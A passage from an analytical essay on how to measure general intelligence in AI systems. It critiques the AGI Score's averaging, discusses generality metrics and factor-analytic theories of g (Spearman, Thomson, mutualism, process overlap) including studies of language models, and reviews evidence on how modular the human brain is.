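The ensemble wins on the geometric mean but loses on the area score with a floor of one point, and wins on both with a floor of two. Fourati sets the floor at one millionth, which gives the ensemble a geometric mean of 16 on the 0 to 100 scale in the paper's definition. But GPT-5's published results fit a scale from 0 to 1, on which the same floor equals 0.0001 points out of 100 and the ensemble's geometric mean is 25.

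Fourati suggests treating the floor as the smallest ability a test can detect. By that standard, one millionth is far too small. The AGI Score uses whole points out of ten in each domain, so a system could have some ability and still get zero if it falls short of the first point. A floor of two out of 100 is well below that threshold, and it would put the nine specialists ahead.

The division into domains affects the geometric mean even more than the ordinary average. Merging storage and retrieval removes the zero from GPT-5's results and raises its geometric mean from 16% to more than 50%.

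A zero may also not deserve so much weight in every domain. A deaf person who signs might score zero for auditory processing. Even with full marks in the other nine domains, they would have an area score of about 38, yet nobody would conclude that they lacked general intelligence. Being unable to store any new memories is different because it prevents learning in every domain. The engine analogy fits abilities that most other abilities depend on, but any average treats all ten domains as interchangeable.

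Burnell and colleagues do not combine their ten faculties into one number, so they do not have to choose a floor. They regard a result below the human median on any faculty as a significant weakness, so nine perfect faculties cannot make up for a failure in the tenth. The deaf person would still have a weakness on the profile, though. Burnell and colleagues also leave processing speed out of the ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and networks, whereas it makes up a tenth of the AGI Score.

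### Balance without integration

Suppose a developer gives the ensemble a tenth specialist, which scores 100 in the missing domain. All ten scores are now 100, so every power mean is 100, whatever the floor. The formula uses only these ten separate results. None of them measures whether one part of the system can use information held by another, so no way of averaging them can reveal it. Fourati nonetheless presents the area score as a measure of integration as well as balance.

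Any evidence of integration therefore has to come from the tasks themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their domains depend on one another and that some of their tests deliberately combine abilities. These are the clearest cases:

| Item | Share of the score | What the system has to combine |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-modal binding | 1% | Pictures and the words paired with them |
| Dual n-back | 1% | A stream of images and a stream of sounds, reporting when either repeats an item from two steps earlier |
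| Questions about a long video | 1% | Sight, hearing and working memory over as much as three hours |
| Cross-modal association | 2% | Names with faces or voices, remembered two days later |
| Film recall | 1% | Sight, hearing and long-term memory |
| Theory of mind | 2% | Reasoning and general knowledge, to work out what another person believes |

Together these items make up 8% of the score. Ten specialists that shared nothing could fail them all and still score 92% by doing everything else perfectly. The geometric mean would be only slightly lower, at 91%. This count is narrow, since Hendrycks and colleagues add that recognising an image takes knowledge as well as vision and that advanced mathematics takes reasoning. But one specialist can combine such abilities. A program that recognises dogs in photographs has learned the word "dog" along with the shapes, so it doesn't need a separate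 general knowledge program.

Developers can also prepare for the items in the table, for example by building a program that answers questions about films. Hendrycks and colleagues advise testers to reword questions and to try similar ones, which would expose a system that had memorised the answers but not a competent specialist in that type of question. To expose a specialist, testers would have to use combinations that the developers did not expect, as in the improved version of the Metaculus rule.

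Burnell and colleagues go somewhat further. They want to test the two faculties that combine the others, and also how a system brings its senses together, for every combination of senses. But any practical test can include only a small sample of the possible combinations. Their framework has not yet produced results for a real system, and the only profiles they published are of hypothetical ones. They also found large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

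Testing abilities separately is no substitute for testing them together. Reynolds argues that good evidence for each of two steps is not automatically good evidence for the two in sequence. A system might get full marks for remembering lists of nonsense words and for reading short passages, yet forget by page 40 of a contract how page 2 defines "delivery".

### General up to what difficulty?

A domain score also doesn't show which tasks the system got right. Reynolds describes an experiment that added irrelevant text to test questions. Across 32 combinations of model and test, the total score typically changed by less than one percentage point, while scores on individual questions changed by nearly seven points on average, some up and some down. A score of 60 might mean that a system can do the easiest 60% of tasks, or that it succeeds and fails with no obvious pattern, in which case users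 can't plan around its failures.

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, build their measure on this distinction. For them, a fully general system is one that solves all tasks up to some level of difficulty, even if that level is low. A simple assistant could therefore be very general and not very capable. Let h be the difficulty of a task and ψ(h) the share of tasks of that difficulty that the system solves. They define

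capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread: S = √(2 ∫ h · ψ(h) dh − Ψ²)

generality: Γ = 1/S

A system's capability is the area under its curve of success against difficulty. Its spread is zero, and its generality infinite, when it solves everything up to a certain difficulty and nothing beyond it. Spread grows as the system fails more easy tasks and solves more hard ones.

In the worked example, suppose difficulty runs from 0 to q and the ten domains supply equal numbers of tasks at every level. The nine specialists then solve 90% of the tasks at each difficulty. We can't tell from the rival's score of 60 how its successes are distributed, so the table includes two possibilities.

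| System | Capability | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Nine perfect specialists | 0.9q | 0.3q |
| Rival that solves every task up to difficulty 0.6q | 0.6q | 0 |
| Rival that solves 60% of tasks at every difficulty | 0.6q | 0.49q |
| Ten perfect specialists | q | 0 |

If the rival reliably solves the easier tasks, it is less capable than the nine specialists but more general. If its failures are spread evenly over all difficulties, it is both less capable and less general. The rival's AGI Score would be 60% in either case.

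In their experiments, 48 people and 12 programs had to predict or fill in letters in a series. Two of the programs showed this weakness because they assumed that the letters advance by regular steps. They solved some hard series of that kind and were among the most capable programs, but they failed on easy series with other patterns, so they were less general than most of the people.

Generality, as this measure defines it, is useful to anyone who relies on a system, because a perfectly general system that solves one task will also solve every easier one. But someone who sees the nine specialists prove a difficult theorem cannot conclude that they will manage a simple task in the tenth domain.

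Adding the tenth specialist removes the spread, so this measure also gives a perfect result to parts that may share nothing. Unlike the power means, it does not need the tasks sorted into domains, and a tester can include tasks that combine domains. Suppose half of the tasks at every difficulty require two domains and the ten specialists fail all of those. Their capability falls from q to 0.5q and their spread rises from 0 to 0.5q. A rival that solves every task up to difficulty 0.6q, including those that combine domains, then has higher capability and less spread. But the tester decides how many combined tasks to include, and if they made up less than 40% of the tasks at every difficulty, the specialists would still be more capable than the rival.

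The tester also has to decide what makes a task difficult. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tried two definitions of difficulty on the same 419 programs for classifying iris flowers. The more capable programs tended to be less general under one definition (a correlation of −0.32) and slightly more general under the other (0.11). The choice matters even more when comparing machines with people. If difficulty means how hard people find a task, a robot that plays superb chess but cannot walk across a room has mastered a hard task and failed an easy one. If it means the computing power needed, walking may be the harder task, and the robot may look more general.

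## Does a general factor in test scores require a general mechanism?

The AGI Score takes its ten domains from a model of human abilities with the g factor at the top. This factor runs through people's scores on every kind of mental test, but that does not show that one mechanism produces it. Psychologists have known for more than a century that a set of tests can share a factor without a single mechanism behind all of them. If one mechanism did produce g, a set of separate components would lack what makes human intelligence general.

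### Spearman's one factor

Charles Spearman, in *General Intelligence* (1904), compared the school marks of boys at an English preparatory school with their musical talent and their ability to tell which of two nearly identical notes was higher. He found these correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
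| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

Every correlation is positive, a pattern psychologists now call the positive manifold. Boys who were good at Latin and Greek also tended to be good at hearing small differences in pitch, which they did not learn in classics lessons.

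Suppose the tests have only one thing in common, a factor g, and test i correlates with g at aᵢ, which is called its loading. The correlation between any two tests is then the product of their loadings:

rᵢⱼ = aᵢ · aⱼ

Three tests are enough to work backwards to a loading, because

a₁² = r₁₂ · r₁₃ / r₂₃

For classics, with French and English as the other two tests, this gives 0.83 × 0.78 / 0.67 = 0.97, and the loading is the square root, 0.98. The same method gives loadings of 0.84 for French and 0.79 for English. Pitch correlates with classics at 0.66, so its loading should be 0.66 / 0.98, or 0.67. If there is only one factor, pitch should correlate with French at 0.57 and with English at 0.53. The observed correlations were 0.65 and 0.54, which is fairly close for such a simple model.

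Researchers now use software that takes all the tests into account at once. A common method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from person to person and works out its share of the total variance. If K tests all correlate with one another at r, that share is

(1 + (K − 1) · r) / K

When four tests all correlate with one another at 0.5, the first principal component explains 62.5% of the variance in standardized scores. It would still explain 25% if the tests were uncorrelated, so the percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the number of tests. David Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* gives 40 to 60% as the usual figure for people.

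Spearman concluded that dissimilar mental activities correlate because they all depend, to different degrees, on one common function. He added in brackets that it might be a "group of Functions", and researchers have disputed ever since whether it is one function or several.

### Thomson's reply

In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson (1916) used dice to show that test scores can meet Spearman's criterion for a general factor even when none exists. He invented ten "tests" in which a boy's score was the total of certain dice. Of the 145 dice, 109 counted towards only one test and 36 towards several, but none counted towards more than five. Thomson and his students threw all the dice for each of 36 imaginary boys and applied Spearman's criterion to the scores. A value close to 1 was supposed to prove that a general factor existed. The average was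 1.04 (the correction for sampling error can push it above 1).

Thomson had chosen the overlaps carefully, which made the example look contrived. His later version, in *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability* (1951), leaves them to chance:

1. The mind contains N small, independent elements, which Thomson called bonds. Each varies from person to person with the same variance, σ².
2. A person's score on a test is the sum of the elements that the test uses. Test 1 uses a random fraction p₁ of them, so its variance is p₁Nσ².
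3. Test 2 uses a random fraction p₂, so its variance is p₂Nσ². The two tests will most probably share p₁p₂N elements.
4. Only the shared elements make the two scores rise and fall together, so their covariance is p₁p₂Nσ².
5. The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances:

r₁₂ = p₁p₂Nσ² / √(p₁Nσ² · p₂Nσ²) = √(p₁p₂)

The number of elements cancels out, leaving √(p₁p₂). This equals √p₁ · √p₂, which has the form of Spearman's a₁ · a₂, with the square root of each fraction as the loading.

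Take three tests that use 0.25, 0.36 and 0.49 of the elements. Their loadings are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and they correlate at 0.30, 0.35 and 0.42. One factor fits these numbers perfectly, but that is not much of an achievement, because one factor fits most sets of three positive correlations. A fourth test makes the check harder. If it uses 0.64 of the elements, it correlates with the others at 0.40, 0.48 and 0.56. With only one factor, three products must now be equal, and they are:

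r₁₂ · r₃₄ = r₁₃ · r₂₄ = r₁₄ · r₂₃ = 0.168

No element in this model is inherently general. By chance, about 4% of the elements are used in all three of the original tests, but this share shrinks as tests are added. If ten tests each used 49% of the elements, fewer than one element in a thousand would be used in all ten, yet every pair of tests would still correlate at 0.49.

Thomson warned readers not to conclude that general ability was a fiction. He had shown only that Spearman's calculations could not distinguish a general factor from overlapping smaller ones. Statisticians have not solved this problem. In *Measuring mental capacity*, Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013) call the two models statistically indistinguishable, although they imply radically different accounts of how the brain works.

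Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, argues that Thomson's model tacitly assumes general ability. Any bond can contribute to any test, so each bond is already a small piece of general ability, and the model only divides g into parts. Tredoux also objects that hard problems have steps that depend on one another, so adding bonds does not solve them unless something divides the work and combines the results. On Tredoux's argument, any explanation of general intelligence has to include whatever does this.

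The first objection is partly right. A bond is small but useful for many tasks, while a chess program is useful for only one. In the routed system, where each task goes to a single program, we would not expect skill at chess and skill at translation to correlate, since the two tasks share only the router. In the orchestrated system, a request for a summary of a Portuguese letter and a request for a protein structure from a Portuguese paper both use the translator, so across many such systems with translators of different quality, scores on the two tasks would correlate. Thomson's argument therefore applies to ensembles whose parts are reusable. The second objection is the earlier problem of the planner, which the arithmetic of correlations does not solve.

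Psychology also provides evidence against sampling. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) cites Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, who pointed out that some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, though under sampling a narrow test should use few elements. They added that repeating a list of digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating it backwards, though the two tasks should overlap a great deal, and that brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest. Van der Maas and colleagues are unsure how robust these findings are.

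### Abilities that help one another

In Thomson's model, tests correlate because they use the same elements. *A dynamical model of general intelligence* (2006), by Han van der Maas and others, showed that they could correlate even if they used entirely different ones, provided that abilities help one another to grow. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more complicated explanations and so gets better at reasoning. A child who reasons well can work out what new words mean. The theory is called mutualism, and its equation comes from ecology, where it describes species that benefit from one another:

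dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of ability i, aᵢ is its rate of growth, and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach alone, which depends on genes and environment. Mᵢⱼ is the amount of help that ability i gets from ability j. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

so each ability ends up at its own limit plus whatever the others have contributed.

If two abilities help each other equally, by an amount c, the first reaches x₁ = (K₁ + cK₂)/(1 − c²), where K₁ and K₂ are the abilities' limits. Swapping the limits gives x₂. If the limits are unrelated and vary equally across people, the finished abilities correlate at 2c/(1 + c²), which is 0.38 even when the help is quite weak, at c = 0.2. With many abilities that all help each other equally, the correlations are exactly those of a single factor with equal loadings. So g is a real summary of the scores, although nothing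 inside any one child corresponds to it.

Mutualism, unlike sampling, predicts that a high score in one ability will be followed by faster growth in another. Kievit and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, tested this on 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests again about a year and a half later. People with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and vice versa. Mutualism fitted these changes better than either g theory or the theory that people invest reasoning ability in acquiring knowledge. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same in 227 children aged six to eight. They also ran simulations to check that such data could have favoured the rival theories if those had been true.

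These studies covered only two abilities, and they observed growth without intervening, so some third influence might explain the pattern. Gilles Gignac objected on different grounds. If correlations build up as abilities strengthen one another, they should be weak in small children, yet he found the general factor stable from the age of three. Van der Maas and Kan replied that his main premise was wrong. Research on schooling fits mutualism more easily than it fits a single underlying ability. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* (2020) reports that education seems to improve particular skills and not g directly, as one would expect if g were only a by-product of those skills.

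Of the four example systems, only the extensible one has even partial mutualism. In the orchestrated system, for example, improving the translator doesn't improve the chess program. The extensible system, however, could use an existing program to train a new one. If it adapted its chess program to the new board game, a good chess program would lead to a good player of the new game. A population of such systems might in time show a general factor that was absent at the start.

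### A shared bottleneck

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published process overlap theory in 2016. It keeps Thomson's idea that tests draw on overlapping processes but divides the processes into two sorts. Some are specific to one kind of material, such as words or shapes. Others are executive processes used in a great many tests, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions.

The theory also changes the arithmetic. Thomson added elements together, so a person could make up for a weak one with a strong one. Kovacs and Conway multiply. In a simplified version with one process of each sort,

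P(correct answer) = P(executive process succeeds) × P(specific process succeeds)

Suppose someone's executive processes succeed half the time and their verbal processes 90% of the time. They answer 45% of verbal questions correctly, and even perfect verbal processes would raise that only to 50%. Their executive processes also limit their scores on shape puzzles and arithmetic. For someone whose executive processes succeed 95% of the time, scores depend much more on what they know about each subject.

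The theory therefore predicts that tests of reasoning with unfamiliar material, which rely heavily on executive processes, should have the highest loadings on g, and they usually do. This doesn't favour the theory over its rivals, since anyone who believes in a general ability would also expect reasoning tests to measure it best. The theory also predicts that tests should correlate more strongly among low scorers than among high scorers. Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel reported this in 1989, but later results have been mixed.

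Kovacs and Conway would reject the objection that executive processes are a general mechanism under another name, because there are several of them and no single process has to take part in every test. Their theory still gives much less support to the case for narrow components than Thomson's does, because it makes performance on almost everything depend on a small set of widely shared parts. The planner in the orchestrated system is such a part. It cannot translate or play chess, but if it loses track of the goal, every task with more than one step fails, however good the specialists are.

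### One factor across language models

AI researchers have repeated Spearman's study with language models instead of schoolboys and benchmarks instead of school subjects. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks. One factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in typical human samples.

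This does not make language models more general than people. Ilić and Gignac suspected the figure was somewhat inflated because the benchmarks resembled one another more than the tests in a human battery do. They declined to call the factor artificial general intelligence, since that would require evidence from spatial as well as verbal tests, and they thought the benchmarks might be better described as measuring "achievement" than "intelligence".

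The factors a study finds depend heavily on which models and tests it includes. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. The paper presents this as strong evidence of a general capability but also as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models that found separate but correlated factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so part of what looks like general ability across models may be an effect of size.

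Krakauer asked whether the factor changes over time. He collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but more than half were missing, and only 22 models had results on all four of the benchmarks he used most. Those four test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and short programming problems.

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
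| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that developers at first all trained larger networks on more text, so models improved at everything together. Developers then began to specialise, producing models that reason at length before answering, models trained especially for code, and models that rely on tools.

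The last figure, 64%, is based on four models and doesn't support any conclusion about specialisation. Krakauer tested the previous period, which had seven models, by shuffling their scores at random to remove any real correlation. In one shuffle out of twenty, the first component still reached about 64%. With four models, chance would produce that level more often. He does not apply the test to the last period, because four models are too few, and he calls the second factor that seems to appear there a descriptive observation.

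The earlier part of the decline has somewhat better support. On a battery that adds a fifth benchmark, of graduate-level science questions, the share fell from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods, with seven models in each. The share was 90% across all 19 models with complete results, but newer models are better at almost everything, which raises all the correlations. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share dropped to 77%, and only one factor remained clearly significant. So a single factor describes these models well, and the evidence that it is weakening is weak. The data also end in December 2025, before the current generation of models.

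Krakauer goes further and argues that specialised abilities compete with one another beneath the general factor. After he subtracted the first component from the five-benchmark results, the ten correlations between the leftover scores averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. But the subtraction itself produces most of this pattern. All five benchmarks have nearly the same weight in the first component, so each model's leftover scores must add up to roughly zero, with positive scores on some benchmarks offset by negative scores on others. With five tests, this forces the average correlation to about −1/4, almost exactly what he found. The average is therefore no evidence that improving at one skill makes a model worse at another. The positive correlation that remained between the two hardest benchmarks, in mathematics and science, may still be informative.

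### Groups of people

If a general factor can appear without a general mechanism, it might appear in groups, which have no common brain. Anita Woolley, Christopher Chabris and others reported in *Science* in 2010 that it does. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks that included solving puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at others. In the first of the two studies, one factor, which the researchers called collective intelligence, accounted for 43% of the variance. It correlated only weakly with the average intelligence of the members. It was higher in groups whose members were good at reading other people's emotions and took turns evenly in conversation.

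Other researchers had trouble reproducing this. Jordan Barlow and Alan Dennis (2016) found no such factor in groups that worked together through computers. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) did find that groups differed in general ability, but in three studies with 312 people, the members' own IQs accounted for about 80% of the differences, and turn-taking had no effect.

A 2021 meta-analysis supports the original claim. Christoph Riedl, who later ran the number-guessing game with copies of GPT-4.1, and several co-authors combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups. They found a robust factor and concluded that how a group worked together predicted it better than its members' individual skill did. Woolley was one of the co-authors, so the meta-analysis isn't independent, but it draws on far more groups than any of the failed replications.

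The finding matters for ensembles mainly because it suggests that two orchestrated systems with the same twenty programs could differ across a whole range of tasks if one system's planner passed results on more reliably. But every member of Woolley's groups, like the employees in Drexler's comparison with companies, was already generally intelligent. The studies therefore show that coordination adds something to general intelligence, but not whether it could create general intelligence from narrow parts.

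### Why a factor cannot settle the matter for one system

A general factor describes how the members of a population differ from one another, not how much any of them can do. If every language model in Ilić and Gignac's study had scored half as many points on every benchmark, the correlations and the 66% figure would have been the same.

A general factor can also be absent when general intelligence is present. If a laboratory made a hundred exact copies of a system that can do everything people can do, the copies would all get the same score as one another on each test. A general factor is derived from correlated differences in scores, and here there would be no differences.

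Test scores can show a general factor even when the systems tested have no general mechanism. Suppose a hundred companies each build a system that routes every task to one of twenty separate specialist programs, and the richer companies buy better specialists of every kind. A company with a good chess program will usually also have a good translation program. The scores will therefore correlate, and a single factor will account for most of the variance. That factor is the size of the company's budget. If all the companies had the same budget and divided it among the specialists at random, the factor would disappear, even though the design of the systems had not changed.

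In people, too, patterns across a population can differ from patterns within an individual. In *Beyond Structure and Change*, Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues (2026) followed Greek children in four studies to find out whether differences between children reveal how each child develops. In one study, the correlations between tests stayed highly stable over three yearly rounds, but the children who improved broadly in the first year were not the ones who did so in the second. In another, children aged five to seven had 30 sessions of attention training, and their abilities were much less correlated within one child over time than across children. Demetriou and colleagues conclude that the general factor in a population does not determine how an individual's mind develops.

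A researcher has to interfere with a system's parts to learn whether it relies on a general mechanism. Weakening the chess program in the routed system would lower only its chess score, while weakening the router would lower almost every score. Neurologists have long reasoned this way about patients with brain injuries, some of whom lose a single ability while others are impaired in many.

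## How modular is the human brain?

After a brain injury, some people can no longer recognise faces but still read, talk and do sums, while others find every unfamiliar problem harder. The brain therefore seems to have both specialised parts and parts used for many kinds of problem. The balance between them matters because the human brain is the usual example of general intelligence.

### Fodor's modules

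In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that the mind contains modules, which are parts specialised for one kind of input or job. He listed nine marks of a module, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains with examples like these:

| Mark | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Domain specificity | It handles one narrow kind of information | Recognising voices |
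| Mandatory operation | It starts automatically and runs to the end | English speakers cannot hear English as mere noise |
| Limited central access | The rest of the mind gets the result but not the steps | Listeners notice what a sentence means, not how they worked it out |
| Speed | It takes half a second or less | People can repeat speech a quarter of a second behind the speaker |
| Encapsulation | It cannot use information held elsewhere in the mind | An illusion persists after the viewer learns the truth |
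| Shallow outputs | Its results are fairly simple | "Dog", but not "proton" |
| Fixed neural architecture | It has its own brain circuit | An area that detects motion |
| Characteristic breakdowns | Damage can remove it and spare the rest | Motion blindness |
| Characteristic development | It appears on much the same schedule in all children | Single words at 12 months, complex grammar at 24 |

Fodor listed nine marks of a module. A module needs most of them to a fair degree, but he considered encapsulation more or less essential. *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1985) compares a module to a special-purpose computer that can consult only its own database. His favourite evidence was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads on one point inwards and those on the other point outwards. Someone who has measured the lines still sees one as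 longer, so the visual system must be working without that knowledge. Fodor thought encapsulation protected animals, because an animal that saw what it hoped to see would not survive for long.

Encapsulation also helps explain several of the other marks. A system that has access to little information can work quickly and with little computation. It runs whether or not the person wants it to, because it has no access to what the person wants.

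Fodor thought that perception was complex. The eye receives a flat, ambiguous image, and the brain has to infer which solid objects produced it. But perception draws these inferences from a restricted set of premises, while thinking has no such restriction. A chess player's next move, for example, may depend on the position, what the player knows about the opponent, and whether the player is trying to win or lose.

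Forming a belief is even more open-ended. Suppose someone comes home to a wet kitchen floor. The explanation might involve the weather, the age of the dishwasher or a child playing nearby, and nobody could list in advance every fact that might matter. The person also has to judge how well each explanation fits with everything else they believe. An encapsulated system couldn't consider all the relevant facts or make that judgment, because it couldn't access most of what the person knows. Fodor concluded that perception and language are modular but belief and reasoning are not. He thought this was bad news for science, because the more widely a mental process draws on a person's knowledge, the less anyone understands it.

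People often overlook facts they know, so everyday reasoning falls short of this ideal. But Fodor's argument requires only that reasoning can draw on facts from almost any subject, which is hard to deny.

### A mind made entirely of modules

The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, the anthropologist Dan Sperber and the philosopher Peter Carruthers went further than Fodor, arguing that the whole mind consists of modules, including the parts that reason, plan and make decisions. This thesis is known as massive modularity. Cosmides and Tooby compared the mind to a Swiss Army knife.

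Their main argument is evolutionary. Our ancestors repeatedly faced the same problems, such as finding food, shelter and mates. If specialised mechanisms solve such problems faster and more reliably than general ones, natural selection should have filled the mind with them. Richard Samuels, another philosopher, doubts that specialised mechanisms have this advantage, because a few general problem-solvers with a library of specialised programs might do just as well.

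Carruthers adds that a complex organism can evolve only if natural selection can change its parts separately. But many parts do not change separately. An animal cannot easily evolve a different number of lungs without changes to the left-right symmetry of its whole body, and the way brains grow seems to prevent one area from changing size independently of the others. Carruthers also argues that each process must be cut off from some of what a person knows, because a process that had to search all of it would never finish. But a process can have access to information without searching all of it, just as someone can quickly look up one fact in a large library without reading every book.

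Even if these arguments succeed, they establish only a weak kind of module. Carruthers admits that massive modularity is not even remotely plausible if modules need all the features Fodor listed, and he drops encapsulation in Fodor's sense. His modules can use some information from elsewhere in the mind, but not all of it. In *Modularity in Cognition* (2006), Clark Barrett and Robert Kurzban define a module as a mechanism specialised for a particular function. In *Moderately Massive Modularity*, Carruthers describes the mind as massively but by no means wholly modular.

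Massive modularity conflicts less with Fodor's thesis when "module" is defined more weakly. If a module is just a functional specialist, a planning mechanism could be one and still draw on everything a person knows. David Pietraszewski and Annie Wertz argued in 2022 that the two sides meant different things by "modularity". Jonathan Egeland replied in 2024 that most defenders of massive modularity also expect each module to deal with one subject, so a real disagreement remains about how much of the mind consists of such mechanisms.

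There is little evidence that reasoning relies on single-subject modules. One proposed module, for social exchange, would detect people who accept favours without returning them. But people who reason badly about social exchange also have other social difficulties, so they do not seem to have lost one separate part. The g factor is only weak evidence against massive modularity, because modules that share parts would also produce it. Barrett also has an answer to Fodor's objection that something general would have to assign inputs to the modules. It is still unclear how modules for separate subjects could produce a thought that spans several subjects. Carruthers suggests that language combines the modules' outputs, which studies of people who have lost language can help to test.

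Jesse Prinz argued against modularity in 2006, claiming that even perception is rarely encapsulated. In the McGurk effect, people who watch a mouth form "ga" while a loudspeaker plays "ba" hear "da". Fodor's defenders can reply that speech perception is one module that takes in both sound and sight. In another illusion, people who see one flash and hear two beeps report two flashes. The same reply fails there because no plausible single-purpose system handles both flashes and beeps. Meaning also affects hearing. When a noise replaces the start of a word, listeners hear "wheel" in "the _eel is on the axle" and "peel" in "the _eel is on the orange".

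Some apparent effects on perception may be effects on judgement. In one experiment, people who had thrown a heavy ball at a target judged the target to be farther away than people who had thrown a light one. When researchers told people to report only how far away it looked, the effect disappeared, so the effort had probably changed their judgement and not their vision. The strength of the Müller-Lyer illusion also varies between cultures, and hunter-gatherers in the Kalahari are nearly immune to it. This suggests that childhood experience shapes the visual system, but not that adults can correct an illusion by knowing about it. Perception is therefore partly encapsulated.

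### Regions with one job

The best-known candidate for a specialised region is the fusiform face area, on the underside of the brain. Nancy Kanwisher, Josh McDermott and Marvin Chun described it in 1997, using functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. In 12 of 15 people, they found a patch that was more active when the person looked at faces than at common objects. In further tests on groups of five people, the same patch responded more to intact faces than to scrambled ones, and more to faces than to houses or hands. These results made it less likely that the patch was simply responding to complicated pictures or to any part of the human body.

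Isabel Gauthier and colleagues found in 2000 that the face area also responds to cars and birds in people who are experts on them. One interpretation is that the area distinguishes similar members of any familiar category, and faces are simply the category everyone knows best. Activity alone cannot show whether this is correct, because a region can be active during a task without contributing to it.

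Patients provide a different kind of evidence. People with prosopagnosia cannot recognise faces, even those of their families, but some of them recognise most other objects normally. In 1997, after nineteen experiments with a man known as C.K., Morris Moscovitch, Gordon Winocur and Marlene Behrmann reported the opposite problem. C.K. had great difficulty with reading and with recognising everyday objects, but he recognised upright faces normally. Neuropsychologists call such a pair of opposite cases a double dissociation, and it rules out the explanation that mild damage affects face recognition first only because faces are harder to recognise than objects.

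Electrical stimulation supports the same conclusion. In 2012, Josef Parvizi and colleagues passed a current through the face area of a patient awaiting brain surgery. The patient said that the doctor's face had changed into someone else's, while other things in the room looked much the same. Together, these findings are strong evidence that recognising faces depends on some machinery that recognising objects does not. They do not show that this machinery has all of Fodor's marks of a module, such as being innate or fully encapsulated.

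### Thinking without language

The brain has a distinct language network, mostly in the frontal and temporal lobes and usually on the left. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) argue in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* that this network is separate from the brain systems used for reasoning. Part of their evidence comes from people with severe aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Some of them can barely produce or understand a sentence but can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems, plan, and work out what another person believes. Other patients speak fluently but reason poorly.

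In 2005, Rosemary Varley and colleagues studied the arithmetic of three men who had extensive damage to the left side of the brain and severe problems with grammar. The men could still solve problems such as 5 × (6 + 2), where the answer depends on what the brackets enclose, somewhat as the meaning of a sentence depends on its structure.

Brain imaging of healthy people is consistent with this. According to MIT News' *What is language for?*, the regions that process language are not really engaged when people think.

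*Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) reports evidence against the view that reasoning is separate from language. Among people with aphasia, those with worse language tend to do much worse on complex reasoning tests, such as the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, in which the tester changes the sorting rule without warning. But a large stroke often damages several neighbouring areas, so language and reasoning can decline together even if neither depends on the other. One person with severe aphasia and good reasoning is stronger evidence about what reasoning requires than a correlation across many patients.

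The evidence from these patients is also limited, because they used language for decades before their injuries, and it may have helped them acquire the reasoning skills they kept. Watumull argues in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool* that language creates thoughts, mainly for communicating with oneself. That argument draws on aesthetics and linguistic theory, so it doesn't explain how these patients can still reason. The patients are also a problem for Carruthers's proposal. If language combined the outputs of separate modules, people who had lost most of it should struggle with any problem that spans several subjects.

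### A network for hard problems

John Duncan, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, has spent decades studying the brain regions that respond to almost any difficult task, which he calls the multiple-demand network. It includes parts of the parietal lobes, the insula (a fold deep in the side of the brain), and the outer and upper inner surfaces of the frontal lobes.

In 2013, Evelina Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher tested how general these regions are. They gave people easy and hard versions of seven tasks, including arithmetic, remembering locations and ignoring distracting information. The same regions became more active in the hard versions of quite different tasks. The researchers analysed each brain separately, because the position of a region differs from person to person and averaging many brains can make two neighbouring regions look like one. In a study published the year before, they had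 used this method on Broca's area, a part of the frontal lobe that textbooks associate with speech, and found language regions and multiple-demand regions side by side.

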